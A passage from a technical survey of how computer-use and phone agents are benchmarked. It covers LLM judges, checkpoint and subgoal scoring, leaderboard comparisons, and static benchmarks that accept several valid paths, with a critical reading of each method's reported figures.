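Rosset and colleagues designed a judge, the Universal Verifier, to catch more of these failures. It writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's attempt can't influence them. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, checks the agent's claims against those screenshots, and looks separately for unwanted side effects.

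They compared it with WebJudge on 106 Online-Mind2Web attempts by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model. Against human labels, WebJudge with o4-mini rejected 12% of the correct attempts and accepted 40% of the wrong ones. With these error rates, an agent that completed 16% of its tasks would score about 48%. In the earlier study, WebJudge accepted only 10% of SeeAct's wrong attempts. Part of this difference may come from the stricter labels, and part may come from wrong answers by Fara-7B that WebJudge never read.

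The Universal Verifier passed only 8% of Fara-7B's wrong attempts but failed 31% of its correct ones. When Rosset and colleagues used it to rescore GPT-5's Online-Mind2Web attempts, the success rate fell from 62.0% to 48.6%. The lower score may not be more accurate. If the verifier made errors at the same rates on GPT-5's attempts, the true success rate would be about 67%.

After allowing for chance, the verifier agreed with the human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other. When people read its reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They had probably missed some real mistakes, but they may also have deferred to a confident explanation.

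Researchers disagree about whether a judge's design matters more than its underlying model. When Rosset and colleagues gave WebJudge a newer model, it wrongly passed fewer attempts but wrongly failed more, so they credit their verifier's advantage to its design. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) supports the opposite view. On 931 attempts at phone tasks, WebJudge with GPT-5-mini was 87.6% accurate, while a simple judge with the same model was 90.8% accurate and processed about a twentieth as much text and image data.

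A judge can also get better evidence from the requests a page sends to its website. When a shopper applies a filter, for example, the page usually sends a request that names the chosen options. NavEval, a judge introduced in *WebRetriever* (2026), reads these requests as well as the screenshots. It agreed with people on 97.0% of Online-Mind2Web attempts by three agents, compared with 87.0% for WebJudge with o4-mini. NavEval used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so some of the improvement may come from the model rather than the added evidence.

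### Measuring the gap between two agents

The question put to the judge can also change a comparison between agents. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) took attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL-72B at the same 300 AgentRewardBench tasks. They asked a judge model named Astra either whether the agent had probably succeeded or whether the record supported success. With identical attempts and evidence, Claude led by 8.33 points on the first question and by 1.33 on the second. Its lead shrank by 1.17 to 7 points across all five combinations of judge and screenshots they tested.

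Some records lack the evidence a judge needs to tell whether an agent succeeded. In one task, the agent had to select the product in the second row and second column. Claude did so, but Qwen clicked the second product in the first row. The original record didn't show where each product was on the page, so the judge gave both agents the same verdict. When the researchers added the positions, the judge passed only Claude.

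Correcting each agent's score separately can make the comparison between agents less accurate. In one case, a judge underestimated Qwen's score by 6.50 points and Claude's by 5.83, so the gap between them was off by only 0.67 points. After a standard correction, Qwen's score was 1.52 points too low and Claude's was 5.37 too high. Each score was more accurate, but the error in the gap had grown to 6.89 points.

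Wang and colleagues recommend having people label both agents' attempts on a random sample of tasks, and using the model judge to correct for an unrepresentative sample:

estimated gap = *Y*ₛ + β · (*Z* − *Z*ₛ).

*Y*ₛ is the gap according to people on the sampled tasks, *Z*ₛ is the judge's gap on the same sample, and *Z* is the judge's gap on all the tasks. The weight β depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones in the sample. Suppose people find a 12-point lead on 50 sampled tasks. The judge finds a 10-point lead on those tasks but only a 6-point lead on the full set, so the sample probably favours the leading agent. With β at 0.5, the estimate falls to 12 + 0.5 × (6 − 10) = 10 points. If the judge underestimates every gap by the same amount, the error cancels out in *Z* − *Z*ₛ.

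### Human-judged and model-judged scores

The official Online-Mind2Web leaderboard lists human-judged and model-judged results separately. Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation*, a page from the company that carries out the human reviews, gives the leading human-judged scores. Yutori and Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* list results from other judges. The table combines results available by late November 2026:

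| Agent | Human judges | WebJudge | Another or undisclosed judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hark Handoff | 97.7% | Not given | Not given |
| Navigator n1.5 | 97.3% | Not given | Not given |
| Navigator n1 | 78.7% | 64.7% | Not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% | Not given |
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | Not given |
| Browser Use Cloud | Not given | Not given | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Not given | Not given | 92.8% |
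| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not given | Not given | 84.1% |

The best agents now score close to the maximum on the benchmark. Hark Handoff completed only one more task than Navigator n1.5. Navigator n1.5 can also run code inside the web page, according to Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026), so its score doesn't measure only clicking and typing.

The scores in the last column aren't directly comparable with the human-judged ones. Browser Use's developers wrote their own judge, Browserbase tested Claude Opus 4.8 with a different one, and OpenAI didn't disclose how it judged GPT-5.4. The error in any of these scores could be larger than the differences between them.

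Human review is also uncertain. Yutori's first evaluation gave Navigator n1.5 a score of 94.5%, about eight tasks below the verified result. For the verified result, three people independently reviewed the attempts and the benchmark's researchers made a final check, according to Yutori's *What's New* (2026).

Careerflow's review is also expensive, at $3,500 for all 300 attempts. By comparison, running SeeAct with GPT-5 on the whole benchmark cost at most $171, according to the *Online Mind2Web* page of HAL, a Princeton leaderboard. That agent scored 42.3%, the highest on HAL's list, but HAL has paused updates and has no results for 2026 models.

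### Changing websites, blocked access and real orders

Some Online-Mind2Web tasks have expired too. According to the dataset's page, *Online Mind2Web*, its maintainers had replaced 36 of the 300 tasks by November 2025 because they no longer worked or the sites had added CAPTCHAs. Operator's score from early 2025 and Navigator n1.5's from 2026 therefore come from slightly different tests. The replacements affect at most 12 points of the 36-point gap between the two scores, though changes to the websites could also have made the remaining tasks easier or harder.

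Tasks with fixed dates expire especially quickly. Yutori's example is a task that asks whether a restaurant has a table on 1 August 2025. The answer changes as people book, and after that date the question no longer makes sense. In Navi-Bench, a benchmark Yutori developed with the company Halluminate, a program fills in a future date when the test starts and updates the success criteria to match. It can then check the selected date and time by reading the page's code. Updating the date keeps the task valid, but two agents tested a week apart may still find different tables available.

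A website may also block one agent's browser and allow another's, and researchers handle blocked tasks in different ways. *FocusMem* (2026), which presents a memory system for agents, leaves inaccessible tasks out of the total. Suppose an agent completes 180 of 300 tasks and websites block it on another 30. Its score is 60% if the blocked tasks count as failures and 66.7% if they are left out. Rosset and colleagues instead score the agent's conduct and the task's outcome separately. An agent that does everything right until a login page stops it gets full marks for conduct, but the outcome counts as a failure because the user didn't get what they wanted.

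Some tasks are too risky to run on a live site. A shop may charge for and ship a kettle ordered during a test, and a mistaken booking can take a restaurant table from someone else, so a person supervised SeeAct's live attempts. The OSU NLP Group acknowledges that cost, privacy or legal limits may prevent developers from running the full benchmark. It publishes its verdicts on each task so that developers can still compare agents on a smaller set.

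For purchases and bookings, Yutori uses Westworld, Halluminate's set of five simulated shopping and travel sites. The company compared four agents on similar tasks on the real Google Flights and a simulated version. The agents ranked in the same order on both, and each scored 3 to 8 points lower on the simulation. This suggests that a good copy can replace the live site for some comparisons, although Yutori had trained its own agent on the simulation.

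## Checkpoints and subgoals inside interactive tests

If the task is to add a kettle to the basket, a pass-or-fail score gives zero both to an agent that never finds the kettles and to one that opens the right product page but doesn't add the kettle. Some interactive benchmarks therefore also score checkpoints, which are intermediate states that any successful attempt should reach. The agent can still choose its actions.

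### How Mind2Web-Live chooses its checkpoints

*WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to live websites. One task is to find top-rated upcoming adventure films on Rotten Tomatoes, a film review site. An agent can start from the site's home page or a search engine, and can choose the genre before or after sorting the list. The checkpoints are reaching the page of upcoming films, selecting the adventure genre and sorting by popularity.

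The Mind2Web-Live benchmark began with 780 Mind2Web tasks that didn't depend on a particular date. The researchers removed 96 that had expired and 142 that were ambiguous or had no clear checkpoints. The remaining 542 tasks have 2,439 checkpoints, or about 4.5 each. One person recorded each task and marked its checkpoints, and two others reviewed them. Removing the unclear tasks made the scoring more reliable but may also have removed some of the tasks that could be completed in the most varied ways.

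Where possible, the program checks the page's URL, because many sites record the user's choices there. For a task about parking near free wi-fi on Yelp, the URL must contain `WiFi.free`. This check accepts any route to that page and still works if the site moves its buttons. When the URL doesn't show the choice, the program checks which element the agent clicked or what it entered. A check can require an exact match, look for a phrase, or use a language model to compare meanings.

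Checks on clicks are more likely to exclude valid routes. In one task, the agent must add all the extra content for the game Dota 2 to the basket on Steam, a games shop, and the checkpoint is a click on one particular button. An agent that added the items one at a time would fill the basket correctly but miss the checkpoint.

URLs can cause errors too. GPT-3.5 completed 16.5% of the test tasks from an American IP address and 8.7% from a British one. Some of this gap may come from sites that send British visitors to pages with different URLs.

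Checkpoints on live sites also need upkeep. Within three months, 7 tasks had expired and the recorded route had changed for another 11. Software replays the recordings to find such problems, and a person then repairs the tasks. This takes about half as much human work as the original annotation.

### Completion rate and success rate

Like OSWorld 2.0, Mind2Web-Live reports a partial score and a strict one. Its completion rate is the share of checkpoints the agent reaches, and its success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent reaches every checkpoint. On the 104 test tasks, the best agent, which used GPT-4, had a completion rate of 48.8% and a success rate of 23.1%.

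The completion rate and the success rate can move in opposite directions. In an experiment on 130 tasks, Pan and colleagues had a second model judge GPT-4's progress after each action, using guidance based on the human-chosen checkpoints. The completion rate rose from 46.9% to 52.3%, but the success rate fell from 16.9% to 12.3%, a loss of six tasks. The paper calls this an improvement, but only the completion rate improved.

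Partial credit is most useful when few attempts succeed. Pan and colleagues also compared three models on 40 tasks, using recordings and live websites. Deng and colleagues trained the MindAct model on Mind2Web's demonstrations.

| Model | Recorded steps matched | Live checkpoints reached | Tasks completed on recordings | Tasks completed live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct | 44.3% | 25.5% | 4 | 3 |
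| GPT-4 | 28.4% | 41.1% | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.5% | 35.4% | 1 | 4 |

MindAct came first on the recordings and last on the live sites, much like the fine-tuned model in the SeeAct experiment. The live success rates alone are weak evidence of this reversal because they differ by one task. The completion rates are based on roughly 180 checkpoints and differ by 10 to 16 points, although checkpoints within a task aren't independent. The websites had changed in the year since MindAct's training, so its poor live results may come partly from outdated knowledge of the sites.

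### Testing checkpoints on the kettle task

A designer who watches the recorded kettle demonstration might propose four checkpoints:

| Proposed checkpoint | A successful attempt that misses it |
|---|---|
| The search results page was open | Choose "Kettles" in the menu, then filter by blue |
| The list showed only blue products | Sort all the kettles by price and open the first blue one |
| The kettle's own page was open | Press "Add to basket" beside the kettle in the list |
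| The basket holds the cheapest blue kettle | None |

The first checkpoint is bad because it just repeats the demonstrator's choice to search. The second is better, since all five routes in the original graph satisfy it, but it still fails a shopper who picks a blue kettle from a list of kettles in every colour. A program that checks the page's address for a colour filter would fail the demonstrator too.

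A bad checkpoint can reverse a ranking, just as a single recorded path can. Suppose one agent completes 80% of shopping tasks but uses the menu instead of search in 30% of its successful attempts. Another agent completes 65% and always searches. If a checkpoint requires opening the search results page for an attempt to count as a success, the first agent scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% and the second scores 65%.

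Adding checkpoints makes this problem worse when an agent has to reach all of them. If each checkpoint accepts 98% of correct attempts and their errors are independent, five checkpoints together accept about 90% of correct attempts, and nine accept about 83%.

### Essential states on phones

*LlamaTouch* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses checkpoints called essential states for 496 phone tasks. One task is to open Microsoft Excel, installing it if necessary, and go to the login page. The essential states are that Excel is open and that the login page is showing. Installing the app isn't one of them, because Excel may already be on the phone.

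To create the checks, annotators recorded one route through each task and marked what had to match on the screen. Some text, such as "Your cart is empty", must match exactly. For screens whose contents change, the program accepts one that is similar enough. In 441 of the tasks, all the essential states are on a single screen, usually the last, so the method is close to an ordinary outcome check.

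The researchers compared this method with human judgements of almost 2,000 attempts by four agents, 121 of which people judged successful. Comparing every action with the recording identified none of those 121, and a comparison that allowed extra actions identified one. Checking for the essential states identified 96, or 79%.

However, the published percentages imply that the essential-state check also passed 75 attempts that people had judged unsuccessful, or 44% of all its passes. One agent, Auto-UI, succeeded nine times but received 22 passes. Reaching all the listed states evidently wasn't always enough to complete the task, so a list can be too lenient and still reject some valid routes.

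Zhang and colleagues give an example of how a test can wrongly reject a route. If the task is to delete YouTube, an annotator might mark pressing "Uninstall" as essential. But if YouTube isn't on the phone, the agent has no such button to press, even though the requested result already holds. Checking that YouTube is absent from the list of installed apps would avoid this error.

*A3* (Chai, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to check essential states in 20 popular phone apps. The models read an attempt a few screens at a time and list the states it has reached. The original benchmark has 201 tasks, and a revised version by Chai, Tang and colleagues (2025) has 100. In tests on the original version, none of the six agents completed any of the 30 hard tasks. But UI-TARS-7B-SFT reached 41.8% of the essential states in those tasks and GPT-4o reached 8.6%, a large difference that doesn't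 appear in the success rate.

One task in *A3* is to search Booking.com for a one-way flight for two adults. Its essential states include the cities, the date, the number of passengers and "Search results are displayed". A results page is a reasonable checkpoint because the user asked for a search. It would be less reasonable in the kettle task, where the user asked only for a kettle in the basket.

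### What the OSWorld-Pro scores measure

*OSWorld-Pro*, by Zhilin Wang, Yi Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, applies the same idea to long desktop tasks. It has 305 tasks with 2,814 subgoals, the smaller goals an agent must complete to finish a task. A language model divided each task into subgoals, and people corrected the lists. For each step of agents' attempts, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The resulting 67,264 labels are used to test model judges. The best of these judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores both its own attempts and those of other agents.

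Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, which is the share of tasks in which the judge found every feasible subgoal complete. An agent that completes eight of a task's nine feasible subgoals gets no credit for that task. The paper reports 83.4% for the same model on OSWorld, where programs check the final state.

OSWorld-Pro's tasks also involve more applications, an average of 3.45 compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and some run on less common versions of Linux. Agents can take up to 250 steps instead of 100. The 7.7-point gap therefore doesn't show that scoring subgoals is stricter than checking the outcome. To test that, researchers would have to score the same attempts both ways.

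The two figures may not belong to the same model. The paper also attributes the 83.4% to "the top Opus model", and R&D World lists that score for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored 77.7% on OSWorld-Pro, the highest result in the paper. The comparison is clearer for MiniMax M3, a model with downloadable weights, which scored 75.2% on OSWorld and 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro.

Five models scored between 74.8% and 77.7% on OSWorld-Pro. With 305 tasks, the margin of error is about five points, so the benchmark can't rank them reliably. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost equal task scores, but Claude Opus 5 completed 85.6% of feasible subgoals and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.1%. When Claude Opus 5 failed a task, it tended to leave more of it undone than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

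GPT-5.6 Sol was judging its own work in this comparison, which could have helped its score, but on whole tasks it placed four other models above itself. It agreed with the annotators on whether a subgoal was complete in 94.1% of cases, close to the 95.6% agreement between two people. But a task has about nine subgoals, and an error on any of them can change the result. If the errors were independent, the judge would agree with the annotators on all nine only 58% of the time (0.941⁹). Errors probably cluster in difficult tasks, which would raise this figure, but the all-or-nothing score is still less reliable than the judgments of single subgoals.

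Scoring subgoals in a fixed order could bring back path bias. The scoring rules let a step count only towards the current subgoal or the next one, and the judge can't return to earlier ones. To make this reasonable, the researchers left out tasks whose subgoals didn't depend on one another. Yet one published example requires a presentation with an agenda slide, a financial slide and a recommendations slide, followed by consistent styling. An agent could choose the styling first and write the recommendations before the agenda. The finished presentation would be just as good, but a judge that followed the rules couldn't give it full credit.

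The step labels help explain why agents fail. Only 39.0% of MiniMax M3's clicks made progress towards a feasible subgoal, compared with 92.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 40 steps on each infeasible subgoal it attempted, while Claude Opus 5 gave up after fewer than ten. A developer would need to improve MiniMax M3's clicking and teach Claude Sonnet 5 to recognise when a subgoal is infeasible.

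### Unstable behaviour between checkpoints

An agent can pass every checkpoint and still behave erratically between them. It might open the shop's returns policy three times before adding the kettle to the basket. Zhang, Liang and colleagues built GraceBench to measure this in 169 tasks across ten phone apps (*How GUI Agents Fail*, 2026). For each app they made a graph like the one for the kettle task. A model compares each step with the graph and labels it as staying on the path, making no change, leaving the path or returning to it.

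The researchers tested 11 models on every task, once with a short statement of the goal and once with detailed directions. Of the 3,718 attempts, 1,294 succeeded. Of these successes, 51.2% included at least one departure from the graph's routes or a loop of repeated actions.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, 63.9%, but the lowest recovery score. An agent gets full recovery credit for returning to the path in one step, half for returning in two, and none if it never returns. GPT-5.6 Sol returned after fewer than 60% of its departures. It also left the path less often than most models, so its departures may have been harder to repair.

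The 51.2% figure probably overstates how often successful agents went wrong. The graphs contain 2,909 screens and 3,116 transitions between them, just over one per screen. Most app screens offer more choices than that, so an agent that takes a valid route missing from the graph can appear to have made a mistake.

GraceBench's results show that agents can succeed without making every transition labeled required. If success depended on making all of them, each successful attempt would have a completion rate of 100%, and the average completion rate could not be lower than the success rate. With short instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol had a success rate of 63.9% but an average completion rate of 62.6%, so some of its successful attempts must have skipped at least one required transition.

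A second comparison, of 426 cases in which a model succeeded at the same task with both kinds of instructions, supports the same conclusion. The model's completion rate was on average 5.9 points lower with the short instructions. The detailed instructions follow one of the graph's routes, so agents without them had more reason to choose another route.

Loops, in which the agent repeats actions without making progress, are better evidence of wasted effort than leaving the graph's routes. In 126 successful attempts, the agent looped without ever leaving those routes. GraceBench reports success separately from these measures, so an agent that takes an unmapped route gets a worse stability score but doesn't fail the task.

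### Choosing checkpoints that allow other routes

A sound checkpoint is based on what the user asked for, not on how one person did it. The model that wrote OSWorld-Pro's subgoals saw the goal and the list of applications but no demonstration, so its subgoals are less likely to reflect a demonstrator's habits. LlamaTouch's annotators worked from recordings, which is how they could come to mark a button press as essential to deleting an app.

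Checking states instead of actions also helps. Only 99 of LlamaTouch's 1,379 essential states require a particular click or piece of typing. Requiring subgoals in a fixed order is fair only when one makes the next possible, as when an agent must open a document before editing it. OSWorld 2.0 tests its checkpoints against the final state, so it doesn't require a fixed order.

Reviewers can look for routes that the annotator missed, but they won't find them all. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that correct attempts may still fail for this reason, even with two reviewers per task. In *LlamaTouch*, Zhang and colleagues suggest writing several lists of essential states for a task, one for each possible route.

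Designers can also test the checks on attempts they already know to be correct or incorrect. *A3* tested each of its checking programs on three of each. Correct attempts reveal path bias only if they take different routes, since three copies of the demonstration would all pass. Designers need incorrect attempts to find checkpoint lists that are too lenient, like some of LlamaTouch's. If a benchmark has a separate outcome check, they can also look for successful attempts that missed a checkpoint, as in the GraceBench figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

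When a separate outcome check is available, it can decide whether the agent passes. Checkpoints can then be used only to give partial credit and find where attempts fail, so a bad one does limited harm. Such a check is often impossible on live websites. In Mind2Web-Live's test set, reaching the last checkpoint was enough to show success in only 46 of the 104 tasks. In the other 58, scoring also depends on earlier checkpoints, so an agent that takes a route the annotators missed can fail the whole task.

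## Recorded tests that accept several paths

Interactive tests, with or without checkpoints, need working software and someone to write and maintain the checks. Some researchers have tried to credit valid alternatives while still using recordings, which take less work. One method lists several correct actions for each recorded screen. Another joins recordings into a graph that the agent can navigate. A third keeps the single recorded path but lets the agent see its own earlier actions.

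### Several accepted actions for each screen

MobiBench, by Im and colleagues, has 508 phone tasks in 66 apps. For each task, it keeps one reference trajectory from an existing collection and lists the valid actions for each screen in that trajectory. The 4,173 screens have 12,339 valid actions, an average of 2.95 per screen.

In pilot studies, annotators were better at extending and correcting a list of actions than at writing one from scratch. So two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposed candidate actions, and people added missing ones and removed wrong ones. Three annotators then checked each step and decided by majority vote which actions to keep. The 27 annotators weren't experts, so other groups could extend the benchmark fairly easily.

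For the kettle task, the accepted actions for the home page would include all three valid ones, so an agent that opens the category menu passes the first step. But the recording has no screen showing all the kettles. MobiBench therefore shows the demonstrator's next screen, the list of blue kettles, and changes the history as if the agent had searched for "blue kettle". The agent gets credit for starting a five-action route but never has to filter by colour. A single wrong action at any step still fails the whole task.

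AgentNetBench, the static benchmark in *OpenCUA*, uses the same idea for desktop computers. Its 100 tasks, 61 on Windows and 39 on macOS, average 17.63 steps. The researchers removed redundant actions from the recordings and added alternative actions by hand. If the published total of 2,143 actions includes those alternatives, each step has only about 1.2 accepted actions on average, far fewer than in MobiBench.

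AgentNetBench's matching rules depend on the type of action. A click must land inside a box around the target, and a keyboard shortcut must match exactly. For typed text, the benchmark counts how many characters would have to change to turn the agent's text into the recorded text. The agent must also end the task at exactly the right step, so an agent that first opens the basket to check its work could lose credit.

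### MobiBench compared with live attempts

Im and colleagues tested whether accepting several actions makes a static score more realistic. They used one agent, M3A with GPT-4.1, on 105 AndroidWorld tasks. They scored it on recordings, first with one accepted action per step and then with several. They also ran it on working phones, where AndroidWorld's own checks and three human judges marked the attempts. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed, averaged over three runs. Simple screens have up to 25 interface elements on average, and complex ones more than 40.

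| Scoring method | All 105 tasks | Simple screens (43 tasks) | Moderate screens (46) | Complex screens (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording, one accepted action | 16.2% | 20.9% | 6.5% | 29.2% |
| Recording, several accepted actions | 34.0% | 41.9% | 21.7% | 47.9% |
| Live, AndroidWorld's checks | 30.6% | 44.6% | 23.2% | 14.6% |
| Live, human judges | 32.3% | 46.5% | 24.4% | 17.4% |

Accepting several actions doubled the static score and brought it within two points of the human one. The paper describes this as 94.72% agreement with human evaluators, which sounds as if the recording and the judges gave the same verdict on about 95% of the tasks. But the figure can be reproduced from the two averages alone:

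1 − |33.97 − 32.27| / 32.27 ≈ 94.7%.

The same formula gives the paper's figures for AndroidWorld's checks (about 94.9%) and for the single-path recording (about 50.1%).

Two averages can be close even when many individual verdicts differ. MobiBench passed about three fewer tasks than the judges did among those with simple or moderate screens, and about five more among those with complex ones. The two methods therefore disagreed on at least eight of the 105 tasks in an average run, so they agreed on at most about 92% of tasks, and possibly far fewer. For complex screens alone, the formula gives −76%. AndroidWorld's checks were within three points of the judges in all three groups.

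Im and colleagues attribute the high score on complex screens to the way MobiBench returns the agent to the reference trajectory. People tend to record the shortest route they know. If an agent chooses a valid but longer route, MobiBench credits its first action and then returns it to the recorded route, so the agent avoids the extra steps where it might have failed. Complex screens also tend to have more valid actions, so the agent has more ways to pass each step.

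This can't be the whole explanation, because the single-path test also gave a higher score than the judges on complex screens (29.2% versus 17.4%). To pass that test, the agent itself had to choose every action on the short route. The supplied history may have helped, but the difference is only about two tasks and could be due to chance.

MobiBench's scores on simple and moderate screens are slightly low, possibly because a single mistake fails the task. On a working phone, the agent could sometimes notice a mistake and correct it.

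Single-path scoring also narrowed the gap between two models from 10 percentage points to about 4. GPT-4.1 completed 42.7% of all 508 tasks and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini completed 32.7%, each with its best set-up. When only one action per step was accepted, they scored 27.4% and 23.0%.

Even when a static test accepts several actions, a single type of step can sharply lower a model's score. GUI-OWL 7B, a small model trained to operate phones, completed none of MobiBench's tasks. When Im and colleagues left out the steps for opening an app and declaring the task finished, it completed 36.2%. Three other small models completed between 1.6% and 7.7% of tasks with those steps included, and between 29.3% and 39.0% without them. The researchers suggest that the models saw too few examples of these two actions in training, since each occurs only once per task. The models may also have learned different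 conventions for starting and ending a task.

### How often single-path scoring rejects a valid action

The 66% chance of wrongly penalising a valid action that Im and colleagues give as an upper limit comes from the average number of valid actions per step:

1 − 1/2.95 ≈ 66%.

The calculation assumes that agents choose at random among the valid actions and that every screen has the same number of them. If half the screens had one valid action and the other half had 4.9, the average would still be 2.95. But a random choice would never be penalised on the first half and would be penalised about 80% of the time on the second, or 40% overall.

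Real agents don't choose at random, and the AndroidWorld comparison gives a rough idea of how often they differ from the demonstrator. In it, 34.0% of attempts had an accepted action at every step, and 16.2% matched the demonstrator at every step. So nearly half of the attempts that passed the looser test probably passed the stricter one too. If those attempts were five steps long, about 86% of valid actions matched the recording (0.86⁵ ≈ 0.47) and about 14% were penalised. If they were nine steps long, about 8% were penalised. If the chance of a penalty were 66% at each step, fewer than one in 200 valid five-step attempts would match throughout.

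These estimates are close to the upper limit of 14% from the *CoCo-Agent* sample. Even this much lower rate is enough to halve the score on whole tasks.

### AgentNetBench and success on OSWorld

*OpenCUA* reports a clear positive correlation between step success on AgentNetBench and task success in an interactive test with a limit of 15 steps. The paper gives both kinds of score for these five models, with OSWorld-Verified as the interactive test:

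| Model | AgentNetBench steps matched | OSWorld-Verified tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenAI's computer-use model | 73.1% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% |

Across these models, scores on the recordings and on OSWorld-Verified have a correlation of about 0.96. But the models form two groups, and the gap between the groups accounts for most of the correlation. Among the top three, OpenCUA-7B scores higher than OpenAI's model on the recordings but slightly lower on OSWorld-Verified. The OpenCUA models had trained on other demonstrations from the same collection, which raised their scores on the recordings, according to the paper.

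The researchers describe the relationship as a power law, in which small differences in step success produce large differences in task success. The earlier formula for independent steps behaves similarly. For tasks of five actions, it predicts a success rate of about 31% for OpenCUA-32B, close to the actual 29.7%, but about 11% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which completed only 3.0%. Weak models may have more trouble when they have to continue from their own mistakes.

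These results don't show how much accepting additional actions improved the correlation. To find out, the researchers would have to rescore the same answers with only one accepted action per step.

### Joining several recordings into a graph

A benchmark can store the screens from several routes, so that it doesn't have to return an agent to a single one. One person might record the kettle task by searching, and another by opening the category menu and filtering. Both recordings contain the list of blue kettles, so a program can join them at that screen. If an agent opens the menu, it sees all the kettles and has to apply the filter itself.

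*ColorBench* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds such a graph for 175 long phone tasks in 21 apps. The shortest routes average more than 13 steps, and 101 tasks involve more than one app. Each task has at least two correct routes and several common wrong turns.

The researchers collected screens in two ways. To cover the main pages of each app, they had one model list the buttons on a page and another press them. For the long tasks, people worked through several routes on real phones and saved a screenshot at each step. A model then inferred which action led from one screenshot to the next, and the researchers checked its answers.

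The difficult part is deciding when two screenshots show the same state. Pressing "add to basket" might change only a small number in the corner of the page. If the program treated the two screens as one, the graph would not show whether the kettle was in the basket. But two screens with different advertisements may be the same for the task. Song and colleagues used written descriptions of the screenshots to find similar pairs. A model then judged whether an action separated the two screens in each pair, and people corrected its mistakes.

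Graphs can grow quickly when an app's screens depend on what the user has already done. A shop with ten products has 1,024 possible baskets, even if each product can be added only once, and several pages may look different for each basket. ColorBench limits its graph to screens that people or models are likely to reach. The tested models used an average of 1.9 onward actions per screen, with a maximum of 17, not counting actions available everywhere, such as going back.

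*Mobile-Bench-v2* started from an existing graph, made by a program that had moved through 49 apps at random. Language models then wrote instructions to fit routes in the graph, which produced more than 12,000 tasks with little human work. Nearly 20% of the longer tasks were unsatisfactory, mostly because of unnatural wording, so the researchers corrected by hand the 800 tasks they used for testing.

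An agent in this benchmark can move through the graph and passes if it reaches the right final page. The paper reports that agents consistently scored higher this way than on a single path, but its detailed results include exceptions. On the shorter tasks, MobileAgent-v2 with GPT-4o rose from 13.5% to 25.6%, but AppAgent-v1 fell from 20.5% to 12.6% with Qwen-VL-Max and from 6.0% to 3.0% with GPT-4V. Both AppAgent-v1 agents evidently lost more by having to continue from their own earlier choices than they gained from the extra routes.

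*ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used graphs for apps that are awkward to test live. The researchers interviewed 28 people aged 59 to 84 and collected 249 requests these people might make to a phone agent, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it." Agents attempted 130 of these on working phones. The other 119 involved payments, messages, ride-hailing, shopping and travel, so the researchers recorded several routes through each task and merged them into a graph. To pass one of these tasks, an agent had to follow recorded actions to the end of the graph and then announce that it had finished.

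| Model | Live tasks completed | Graph tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 76.2% | 16.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 68.5% | 20.2% |
| UI-Venus-1.5 | 50.8% | 31.1% |

Of these four models, the one that did best on the live tasks did worst on the graphs, and vice versa. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the graph test may be partly responsible for the lower scores, because it requires every action to match a recorded one. However, the two sets contain different tasks in different apps, and a model judged the live attempts. The graph tasks may also be harder, and some models may be better at using those apps.

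It is still unclear how well a graph score predicts live success. Song and colleagues ran some of ColorBench's tasks on a real phone and report that the graph reproduced the main causes of failure, but they give examples and don't compare success rates. To find out, the same agents would have to attempt the same tasks both on the graph and live.

### Letting the agent keep its own history

Lu and colleagues' Semi-Online Performance is the own-history score from the earlier comparison of static and interactive tests. It gives the agent its own history instead of the recorded one, but still checks each action against AndroidControl's recordings and stops at the first mismatch. If an agent searches for "blue kettle" and then opens the first result without sorting, it has completed one of four steps, so its progress score for the task is 25%.

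The measure followed AndroidWorld success more closely than ordinary step scores did. The researchers report that it accounted for 93% of the variation in that success, but across the models in their main results the figure is about 60%.

A model's lead in matching recorded steps can disappear when it has to work from its own history. With supplied history, AgentCPM-GUI-8B matched 69.2% of AndroidControl's steps and Qwen2.5-VL-7B matched 52.7%. With their own histories, the two models had almost the same progress scores, 17.1% and 17.4%. On AndroidWorld, which tests agents on working phones, AgentCPM-GUI-8B completed fewer tasks than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 16.4% compared with 22.0%.

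The measure ranks models more reliably than it predicts how often they succeed. UI-S1-7B, the model Lu and colleagues trained, completed 16.3% of the recorded tasks and 34.0% of AndroidWorld's. The tests use different tasks, and the recorded one also rejects valid alternatives and gives the agent no chance to correct a mistake.

Small differences in the measure aren't reliable either. The researchers trained many versions of their model and gave each a combined score, the average of its progress and task success rate. One version scored 22.3 and completed 30.0% of AndroidWorld tasks, while another scored 22.6 and completed 24.0%. Both were trained on the same amount of data, but their training handled mismatches differently.

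Lu and colleagues also trained UI-S1-7B much as the measure tests it, by having it continue from its own history on recordings, so the model might do especially well on the measure. But its advantage wasn't limited to recordings, because it also had the highest AndroidWorld score of the 7B and 8B models in their comparison.

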